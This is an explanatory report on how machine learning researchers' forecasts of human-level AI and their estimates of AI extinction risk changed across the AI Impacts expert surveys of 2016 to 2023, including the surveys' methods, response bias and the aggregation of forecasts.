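# How machine learning researchers' AI timelines and risk estimates changed after ChatGPT and GPT-4

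## The surveys, the two groups and the two explanations of their disagreement

Much of what the public hears about when AI will match human workers, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, comes from surveys of people who know the field. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. For years these researchers, taken together, expected human-level AI decades later than a second well-informed group, made up of people who work on catastrophic risk from AI, fund that work or regularly forecast it. The researchers also gave lower odds of catastrophe. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable model GPT-4 in March 2023. By October 2023 the researchers' expected date for human-level AI had moved 13 to 48 years closer, depending on the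 question, but their estimates of extinction risk had not risen.

The disagreement predates ESPAI. Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that some people worried superintelligent AI might arrive within a few decades, while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. They polled experts to find out how opinion was distributed, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. The poll did not establish why informed people disagreed so much, or whether new evidence would bring them together.

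### Who belongs to which group

Broad machine learning researchers here are people who publish at the main AI conferences and journals, whatever they think about risk. The risk-focused communities are people who work on, fund or regularly forecast catastrophic risk from AI. Many of them have ties to AI safety research or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) helps show who is in this second group. Its survey went to 135 researchers at organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy. The list also includes AI Impacts, which surveys the first group but by this measure belongs to the second.

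The two groups overlap in other ways. The ESPAI participants who agreed to have their names published in 2023 include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has become one of the best-known voices on AI risk, and the safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Neel Nanda. By July 2026, worry about losing control of AI was common enough inside the industry that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. "Group" here means a population whose members' views vary widely around a typical one.

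The two groups' typical views did differ. According to *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, the researcher Rob Bensinger sent a short survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues in 2021, and 44 replied. Their median answers to two questions about AI leading to a drastically worse future were 20% and 30%. A year later, the median ESPAI answers to two questions about AI causing human extinction or something similar were 5% and 10%. The comparison is rough because Bensinger asked about a broader class of bad outcomes, his sample was small, and respondents to the survey by Clarke and colleagues gave a median of only 10% for an existential catastrophe.

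### How ESPAI works

AI Impacts writes individually to people who published at certain venues in the previous year. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). The survey team gathered about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Where they checked, the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the new sample held very similar opinions to the whole sample, so adding venues probably had little effect on the results.

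The invitation deliberately described the topic in vague terms, as "the future of AI progress", and did not mention risk. To test whether payment would raise the response rate, the team first offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another random 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The team then sent at least four reminders. The questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes.

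The survey's 15% response rate is ordinary for this kind of work. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, in which surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect a rate nearer 10%. A similar recent survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. This comparison gives some reassurance about the effort that went into the survey, but it doesn't show what the other 85% think.

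AI Impacts randomly assigns many of its questions, and different versions of the same question, so each respondent sees only part of the questionnaire. A survey of 2,778 people can therefore report 774 answers to an important question without anyone having skipped it. Random assignment also lets the team measure how much the wording matters. For questions about dates, half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for an event to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half estimate the probability that it will happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both versions are meant to capture the same forecast, but they produce different results. In 2023, respondents who estimated years put a 50% chance of human-level AI 17 years away, while those who estimated probabilities put it 34 years away.

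AI Impacts gives the two versions equal weight. It fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points. The curve for respondent *i*, *F*ᵢ(*t*), gives the probability that the event has happened by year *t*. The aggregate forecast is the average of these curves, and the 50% date is the year in which that average reaches 50%. This year may differ from every respondent's own 50% date and from the median of those dates.

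The surveys define human-level AI in two ways, and the difference affects every number that follows. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines working without human help can outperform people at every task and cost less. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists once somebody could build machines that meet the same standard for every occupation. For both, respondents are told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), however, describes the survey's HLMI as AI that matches an ordinary person in most professions, a much lower standard than the definition respondents read.

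In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for FAOL was more than sixty years later than the one for HLMI, even though the two seem to be nearly the same event, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possible cause is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Another is that the FAOL question follows others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, which may bring the hard cases to mind. A single "expert date for human-level AI" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question it came from.

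The extinction question has three wordings, and each respondent gets one. In the basic version, respondents give the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." Another version specifies that the cause is human inability to control AI systems, and a third, new in 2023, adds a limit of 100 years. In a separate question, all respondents divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad.

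### Who answers, and who does not

The main worry about ESPAI is that people who fear AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported several complaints of this kind. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she does most emails from strangers, and suspected that the survey drew junior people and those eager to be heard. Critics also objected that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism.

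AI Impacts replies that most recipients could not have known what the survey would ask. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, so few people dropped out when asked about extinction. In 2022 the lead researcher, Katja Grace, also sent invitations under different logos and affiliations, including Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and none at all. She saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she does not call this a careful experiment. The AI safety community's share of respondents was also small, at most roughly the 10.3% who said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

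The completion figures, including the 95%, are weaker evidence than they look because they cover only people who started answering. They exclude people like Dietterich, who looked at the questions and left. AI Impacts estimates that about 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and the median answer was 5%. Even if the 10.3% of respondents with a special interest in the subject all belonged to that group and were removed, about 53% of the rest would still have given 5% or more. A surplus of safety researchers therefore cannot explain the result. A milder response bias across the whole field is harder to rule out. If researchers who put the risk at 5% or above were about 1.4 times as likely to answer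 as everyone else, their true share would be only half, and any stronger bias would mean that the true median was below 5%.

Response rates differed between kinds of researcher. Grace and colleagues looked up public details for 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate, and people in industry at 61%. Neither gap seems to distort the risk figures much, since highly cited respondents were about as likely to be worried as the rest, and the median estimate of extinction risk was the same in industry and academia. But public records do not show what the 85% who did not respond think about AI.

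AI Impacts' best reply is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of such machines also gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. These respondents were unlikely to have signed up out of alarm, so a large bias from motivated worriers is hard to believe, although this does not prove the number is right for the field. A steady bias also distorts estimates of change over time less than it distorts any single figure, because it pushes every wave in the same direction. The comparison between 2022 and 2023 would be less reliable if the kind of person who responds had changed between those years, when AI was suddenly in the news every day.

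### Fresh samples and returning respondents

A second limit, which a perfect response rate would not remove, is that ESPAI is a repeated cross-section. It puts the same questions to a fresh sample each time, whereas a panel questions the same people more than once. The 2022 survey went to people who had published in 2021, and the 2023 survey to people who had published in 2022.

Suppose ten researchers in a department expect human-level AI in 40 years, and a year later the department's average forecast is 30 years. All ten may have cut their forecasts by a decade, or five may have left and been replaced by five who already expected it in 20 years, with nobody changing their mind. Only asking the original ten again would show which happened. Individual views can also change while the average stays the same, if some people grow more worried and others less so.

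Turnover among respondents could have contributed to the shift, since the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years. But it probably wasn't the main cause. Grace and colleagues found that time in the field had no significant effect on forecasts of HLMI, and fourteen months is a short time for newcomers to bring the average forecast 13 years closer. Many individuals very likely changed their minds, but ESPAI's published results cannot show which ones did or why. The Forecasting Research Institute now has a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose findings *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* draws on. However, the panel's first results date from 2025, too late to record anyone's views before ChatGPT.

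### Information or selection

The information explanation is that the two groups disagreed because one had evidence or arguments that the other had not taken in. If so, sharing them should settle the disagreement. The risk-focused communities had spent years on forecasting and on why advanced AI systems might be hard to control, while someone working on, say, medical imaging had no professional reason to do so. Only 7.6% of ESPAI respondents in 2023 said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI might arrive.

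The selection explanation holds that people with different prior beliefs or temperaments join each group. The groups therefore disagree before any discussion, and may well still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Something like this initial difference appeared at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before the event began, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from ESPAI was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The wording and answer format differed somewhat, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

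Selection can skew the sample of researchers too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Students who expect AI to end badly also have a reason to choose another career.

The two explanations are difficult to separate because both can apply to the same person. Someone already uneasy about AI might look for arguments about its risks and become more uneasy after finding them. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them little. Thinking about the subject may have raised their estimates, or high estimates may have led them to think about it more. Grace and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

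## 2016 to mid-2022: surveys that barely moved

The main forecast of machine learning researchers across the field hardly changed in the six years before ChatGPT. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061, and in 2022 they gave the same chance by 2060. There was a good deal of strong new evidence in those years, which ought to have moved the forecast earlier if researchers had expected human-level AI late because they had missed some evidence.

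### Four surveys, three definitions

The poll that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 makes a poor baseline. They wrote to attendees of conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. HLMI in this poll only had to do most jobs as well as a typical person. The most-cited authors' median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050, ten years later than the whole sample's. The poll is more useful for showing how the groups differed on risk. People from the AGI conferences gave an average chance of 24% that HLMI would end in existential catastrophe, while the most-cited authors gave 8%. One of those conferences was about the impacts and risks of AGI, so its audience had come partly out of interest in the subject.

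*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported on the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which aimed for a sample that represented machine learning as a whole. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of the 1,634 NeurIPS and ICML authors contacted responded, or 21%. The survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which ESPAI has used since, was a much more demanding version of Müller and Bostrom's. The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, and gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 50% chance within 122. Seniority and citation counts did not predict respondents' answers, but the region where they had been undergraduates did. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

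Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran the next survey, mostly in September and October 2019, and reported it in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences and received 524 responses, 296 of them usable for the forecasts. Machines now only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This standard was easier than the one in the 2016 survey and had no condition about cost, so it should have produced an earlier date. The forecasts were also combined differently. ESPAI takes the mean of everyone's curves, while Zhang and colleagues took the median of each of the two parameters that define a curve. Their method gives 2058 for the 2016 survey and 2060 for the 2019 survey, which is not a significant difference. Respondents may have paid little attention to the definition, or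 their forecasts may have moved later and the easier standard offset the shift.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused the 2016 wording. The team contacted about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences and received 738 responses, or 17%. They first published a 50% date of 2059 for HLMI, which small corrections to the code and data later moved to 2060.

Other dates from the same two ESPAI surveys were less steady. Grace and colleagues later compared the surveys and found that between 2016 and 2022 the 10% date for HLMI moved from 2025 to 2029, and the 50% date for FAOL moved from 2138 to 2164. The FAOL dates rest on only 97 and 202 answers, so the 26-year change may be mostly noise. The near-perfect match for HLMI, which rests on 259 and 461 answers, is probably also partly luck. *2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) gives another reason for caution.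 In 2022, respondents given one question format put HLMI 29 years away and those given the other put it 46 years away, a larger difference than the change in HLMI forecasts between the two surveys.

### Asking the same people twice

Zhang and colleagues also assembled a small panel covering 2016 to 2019. They recontacted all 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 replied. After removing unusable answers, they could match 49 people to their earlier forecasts. The panel members saw the 2016 definition of HLMI rather than the new one and answered in the same format as before, which makes this the cleanest comparison available from before ChatGPT. AI Impacts accepts this comparison, although it considers much of the other 2019 data not directly comparable with its own.

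The panel's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, so in a little over three years HLMI had gone from 46 years away to 57. Zhang and colleagues checked whether chance could explain this with randomization tests, which reshuffle the answers between the two years many times and count how often the reshuffled data show a gap as large as the real one. With 49 people and widely scattered answers, this happened too often to rule out chance. In a separate analysis by question format, the change was significant for the half of the panel that estimated probabilities (p = 0.03) but not for the half that estimated years (p = 0.86).

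A panel of 49 could easily miss a real change of several years in either direction. But it does make it seem less likely that individual researchers were steadily moving their dates closer while new arrivals held the average in place, since the panel's members, if anything, moved theirs later. The panel ended too early to show how anyone reacted to the large language models of the 2020s. In 2022 AI Impacts invited everyone who had completed either earlier survey and gave them the questions they had seen before, but its report includes no results for this matched group.

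### Why AlphaGo and GPT-3 left so little trace

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the first ESPAI opened. Grace and colleagues used it in one of their questions, estimating that AlphaGo had played a hundred million practice games to Lee's 50,000. The 2061 forecast therefore already included any effect AlphaGo had on researchers' expectations. It also included a general sense that progress was speeding up, which gave researchers less reason to revise the forecast when rapid progress came. In the survey, 67% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first.

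GPT-3 is a better test because it came after the 2019 survey and well before the 2022 one. OpenAI released this language model in 2020, the same year its researchers published evidence that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size.

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed natural language processing (NLP) researchers in May and June 2022. They analyzed answers from 327 people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible. Of those who took a side, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward AGI, a term that Michael and colleagues deliberately left undefined. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, though respondents guessed, on average, that 47% of their colleagues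 would. Half thought that some problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure.

This counts against a simple version of the information explanation. NLP researchers knew about GPT-3, and most of them still doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough. They must have known the scaling results, though they may not have had an argument about what those results implied. But the scaling claim was strong, and a person could reject it while expecting new methods to produce human-level AI quite soon. Michael and colleagues also did not ask for dates, and their sample leaned toward Americans and Twitter users.

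Researchers also seem to have forecast particular tasks separately from HLMI. In 2019 the expected dates for 13 of 18 milestones were earlier than in 2016. The date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, even though Zhang and colleagues used a stricter standard, asking when an AI would publicly achieve each task rather than when it would become feasible. Their statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the milestones as a whole had shifted. They found no significant correlation between when a person expected the milestones and when that person expected HLMI.

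The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved, which was itself a small update because the expected wait became shorter. Respondents in 2016 put HLMI 45 years away, and the same answer in 2022 would have moved the date to 2067. Müller and Bostrom had noted that predictions about AI tend to cluster at around 25 years away whenever people make them, but ESPAI respondents did not follow that pattern. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) described the timeline as about eight years shorter than it had been six years earlier, and warned that this figure left out the much later answers about full automation of labor (FAOL).

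The eight-year change overstates how much researchers had learned, because most of it is just the passage of time. A better comparison is with someone who held the 2016 forecast and learned only that HLMI had not arrived by 2022. Let *F*(*t*) be the 2016 aggregate probability of HLMI within *t* years. Interpolating from the 10% chance at nine years gives an *F*(6) of roughly 6%. After six years without HLMI, the new 50% date is the point where *F*(*t*) = (1 + *F*(6))/2, or about 53%. The 2016 curve reached that level three or four years after 2061. The researchers surveyed in 2022 therefore expected HLMI perhaps four or five years earlier than this updated 2016 forecast.

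A modest shift in the mix of respondents could easily produce a change that small, and could also hide a larger one. The pool of authors at the two conferences had grown roughly fivefold since 2016, and the forecasts of respondents educated in Asia and in North America differed by 44 years.

### The risk answers

Researchers answered the question about the five long-run effects of HLMI in all three surveys from 2016 to 2022. The 2016 and 2022 figures come from AI Impacts and its collaborators, and the 2019 figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

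| Probability given to each effect | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (median) | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| On balance good (median) | 25% | 27% | 20% |
| More or less neutral (median) | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| On balance bad (median) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad, e.g. human extinction (median) | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Extremely bad, e.g. human extinction (mean) | 9% | 7% | 14% |

The 2016 and 2022 columns are directly comparable because AI Impacts kept the same question and definition of HLMI. The 2019 column is harder to compare with them. Most respondents that year were judging a machine that could do 90% of tasks, which is arguably less dangerous than one that can do all of them. But the new definition may not explain the whole dip to 2%. The panel members had read the old definition, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the panel's overall outlook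 and that of the other respondents, so they combined the two groups into 373 answers. Views on the balance between good and bad effects did not differ significantly between 2016 and 2019 either (p = 0.08). The safest reading is that the median stayed in the low single digits throughout, and that the dip and recovery may not be real.

The median probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, but AI Impacts found that the mean had risen from 9% to 14% and that the median for extremely good outcomes had halved. Opinion varied widely in 2022, with 48% of respondents giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance and 25% giving them no chance.

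Attitudes to safety work changed more. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, and the share who chose "much more" rose from 14% to 33%. Both surveys also included computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system with a slightly wrong objective may produce results nobody wants. The share who put this problem in the top two of five categories of importance rose from 39% to 58%. A good part of the growth in concern therefore came before ChatGPT, while the field's expected date for HLMI barely changed. Researchers may have been persuaded by arguments about risk during those years. But most of the people eligible in 2022 had not been in the 2016 pool, so newcomers with different views could also explain the change.

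The NLP survey suggests a similar level of worry in a neighboring field. Michael and colleagues found that 36% of those who took a side thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. "Plausible" has no fixed probability, so this result can't be converted into an ESPAI answer. Some respondents said the comparison to nuclear war was too extreme and that they would have agreed with a milder statement.

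### The baseline for measuring ChatGPT's effect

AI Impacts closed its 2022 survey on 3 August, about two years after the release of GPT-3 and almost four months before that of ChatGPT. The survey can therefore serve as a baseline for the October 2023 survey, which repeated most of the same questions.

The baseline is firmer for the question about the five long-run effects, which 559 people answered, than for the two extinction questions, which only 149 and 162 people answered. The extinction questions were also new in 2022, so there are no earlier results to compare. The median was 5% for the basic wording and 10% for the one about failure to control AI, although the second event cannot be more likely than the first. AI Impacts suggested that this was due to chance, since different people answered each question, and to people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general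 one. Many people also answer in round numbers, and according to the post that Stein-Perlman shared, the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. A few different respondents could therefore have doubled or halved it.

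## October 2023: the expected date of human-level AI moves 13 to 48 years closer

In October 2023, fourteen months after closing its previous survey, AI Impacts asked a much larger group of researchers nearly the same questions. The 2022 respondents had given high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of existing by 2060. The 2,778 respondents in 2023 put that date at 2047. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the 50% date moved from 2164 to 2116.

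Grace and colleagues give the dates from all three surveys:

| Aggregate forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved only two years earlier, much less than the 50% date, and it is still later than the one they gave in 2016. The 48-year drop for FAOL is weaker evidence of a change than its size suggests, because the 2022 date was the latest of the three surveys' dates and came from only 202 people. The 2023 FAOL date is 22 years earlier than the 2016 one.

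Forecasts for particular tasks hardly moved at all. The survey covered 39 tasks, each of which about 250 people judged. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. For the 32 tasks that also appeared in 2022, the 50% date moved earlier in 21 cases and later in 11, and the average change was one year earlier. In 2023 researchers expected 33 of the 39 tasks within ten years. The other six, which Grace and colleagues list with their expected waits, were:

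- working out the equations that govern a virtual world (12 years)
- replicating a machine learning paper (12 years)
- wiring a new house (17 years)
- researching and writing a machine learning paper (19 years)
- proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (22 years)
- solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics (27 years)

A few forecasts changed a lot, including two that AI Impacts highlighted in its summary of the results. The expected wait until AI could write a bestselling novel fell by more than half, which put the date at about 2030. Respondents also expected machines to be able to take over AI researchers' jobs a quarter of a century earlier than the 2022 respondents had.

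Although researchers expected HLMI sooner, their forecasts of what would follow it did not change. In both years, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

### From three answers to one date

The expected date for HLMI changed by 13 years, but the dates for the tasks changed by only one. Much of this difference comes from how AI Impacts turns answers into a date.

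To fit a gamma curve to a respondent's three points, the analysts choose the shape and scale that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (*p* − *F*(*t*))²

Here *p* is the probability and *t* the number of years at one of the points, and *F*(*t*) is the height of the curve at *t*. The 50% date is the year in which *F̄*(*t*), the average of everyone's curves, reaches one half.

An example with three invented respondents, Ada, Ben and Carl, shows what this does. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose their answers lie exactly on the simplest kind of gamma curve, *F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the number of years until that person's 50% date.

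| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance of HLMI within 36 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1.5 | 10 | 33 | 92% |
| Ben | 6 | 40 | 133 | 46% |
| Carl | 30 | 200 | 664 | 12% |
| Average | | | | 50% |

The aggregate forecast puts HLMI 36 years away, which is nobody's own answer.

Now suppose Ben moves his 50% date from 40 years away to 20, while Ada and Carl keep theirs. The average now reaches 50% after 25.5 years, when Ada's probability is 83%, Ben's is 59% and Carl's is 8%. The aggregate 50% date is more than ten years closer, although Ben's revision raised the average at 25.5 years by only about eight percentage points, from 42% to 50%. The 10% date barely moves, from 3.7 years away to 3.0.

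The reason is the slope of the average curve. For a small change, the shift in the date is roughly the rise in probability divided by the slope:

Δ*t* ≈ Δ*p* / *F̄*′(*t*)

Ada, Ben and Carl disagree so widely that their average probability rises by only about 0.7 percentage points a year between 25 and 36 years out. An eight-point increase therefore brings the expected date more than ten years closer. The average rises much faster in the early years, so the 10% date barely changes.

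Suppose the same three people also forecast a narrow task, with 50% dates 4, 6 and 9 years away. Their average probability reaches 50% after 5.9 years and rises by about six percentage points a year around then. The same eight-point rise would move the 50% date about 1.2 years closer, to 4.7 years away.

### Why HLMI moved thirteen years and the tasks one

The real curves have the same features. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recalculates the 2023 results and gives the dates at which each average curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%. For HLMI these are 2031, 2047 and 2110, so the curve takes 16 years to rise from 20% to 50% and another 63 to reach 80%. The FAOL curve is even flatter, reaching 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (Grace and colleagues have 2116) and 80% in 2843. When a curve is this flat, a modest change of opinion will move its dates by decades.

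The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The 2022 forecast gave a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, and a straight line between those points passes through 33% in 2047. Average curves of this kind climb fastest in the early years, so the 2022 figure for 2047 was probably nearer 40%. The estimated chance of HLMI by 2047 therefore rose by about ten percentage points, which sounds like a much smaller change than "thirteen years closer".

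The 13-year and 48-year changes are similar as a share of the wait that remained. In October 2023 the old HLMI date was about 36 years off and the old FAOL date about 140 years off, and the new dates cut each wait by roughly a third. The tasks' dates still moved less by this measure, but the gap is smaller than it is in years. Most of the tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates could not have moved 13 years closer, and a one-year change is perhaps a tenth or a fifth of the wait.

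The 13-year shift is not necessarily an artifact of averaging curves. Grace and colleagues also compared the raw answers of respondents who had estimated years, without fitting curves. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after dropping a share of the highest and lowest answers. The trimming is essential because some people answer "never", which the team recorded in 2023 as 100 million years. As a result, the plain average wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

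After trimming, the average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years (p = .0001). For FAOL it was 37.5 years shorter, with an interval from 13 to 62 years (p = .0052). Chance is a poor explanation for either change, though the size of the FAOL change is very uncertain. The differences seem to be in years of waiting rather than calendar dates. If so, a little over a year of each is just the time that passed between the surveys, which doesn't change the conclusion for HLMI or FAOL.

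A one-year difference matters more for the tasks, where it makes up most of the change, so the significance test probably makes their shift look slightly stronger than it is. Seven of the 32 repeated tasks show a significant difference at the usual 5% level, when chance alone would produce one or two, and the expected dates for all seven moved earlier. Five of them involve language: translating speech in a new language with the help of subtitled films, transcribing noisy speech, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions that have no settled answer, and writing a bestseller. The other two are reconstructing a scene on video from a new angle and having a two-legged robot outrun the fastest humans through city streets.

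That is roughly the pattern to expect if researchers were reacting to chatbots, although Grace and colleagues report no data on why anyone's forecast changed. In those fourteen months, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google and Anthropic released chatbots too, two widely publicized open letters warned about AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. The letters could have made human-level AI seem closer without giving researchers any information about what the systems could do, but it is harder to see how they would have led researchers to expect AI to transcribe noisy speech sooner.

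Flat curves and long waits only partly explain the revisions. Respondents in both surveys thought publishable mathematics by AI was a distant prospect, so that forecast had plenty of room to move, but its trimmed average barely changed. The interval around that result is about seven years either way, so the comparison could have missed a moderate change. The trimmed average wait fell by 22 years for the job of AI researcher and by 32 years for whichever occupation respondents thought would be among the last to be automated. The largest revisions came on questions about whole jobs and about all tasks together. One plausible explanation is that researchers had become more confident that a single kind of system would be good at many things, which matters far more for a forecast about "every task" than for one about folding laundry.

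Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016, researchers in 2023 expected 15 to be achieved later than the 2016 respondents had, even though they expected HLMI sooner. This gives less support to the idea of steady acceleration. Some of the delay is unavoidable, because a task that people in 2016 expected by 2022 must get a later date if respondents in 2023 consider it still undone. Even so, the mismatch suggests that respondents did not produce their HLMI forecasts by combining forecasts for particular tasks, which fits the lack of correlation that Zhang and colleagues found in 2019.

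### What the wording changes

These forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, the forecast wait for HLMI was 17 years when people estimated years and 34 when they estimated probabilities. Adamczewski's table of the raw answers, with no curves fitted, shows the same effect. Among people who estimated years, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. Among those who estimated probabilities, the median chance was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. Grace and colleagues do not know which format gives the more accurate forecast.

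The choice between HLMI and FAOL makes an even bigger difference, 69 years in 2023. From testing the questions, Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. Respondents may also read the FAOL question as asking when employers will adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

If a change of format can double the answer, why believe a change of 13 years? Because both surveys used both formats. Suppose a respondent's answer is a belief plus some distortion from the wording:

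answer = belief + wording effect

If the wording of the questions shifted answers by the same amount in both years, it does not affect the change between them.

The two formats produced forecasts 17 years apart in both 2022 and 2023. Grace gave waits of 29 and 46 years for 2022, and these fell to 17 and 34 in 2023. Each wait was 12 years shorter, and each expected date about 11 years earlier. The 2022 figures predate some small corrections to the data. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was closer than the combined forecast from 2022.

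The HLMI question also stayed the same. In both the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) and the 2023 survey, respondents give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Other questions use 50 years instead of 40. The 40 was originally a mistake, and the team kept it so that the surveys would match.

The gap between the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, so the FAOL wording doesn't add a fixed number of years. It comes closer to multiplying the wait. FAOL was 3.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2022 and 3.9 times as far away in 2023, although the ratio was only 2.7 in 2016. The direction of the change was the same under every wording the team tried, but its size in years depended on the question. The 13-year and 48-year figures measure the same shift on very different scales, and the 13-year figure is much more precise.

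A third estimate of the timing comes from respondents' reports of how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues extended each person's rate of progress in a straight line, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24-year wait for HLMI than to the 93-year wait for FAOL. It supports the earlier date only weakly, because human-level performance in most research areas need not add up to machines that can do everything. The projection also assumes steady progress, whereas 60% of respondents said they had seen progress accelerate during their careers. Accounting for acceleration would shorten the projection.

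### Whether the two samples are comparable

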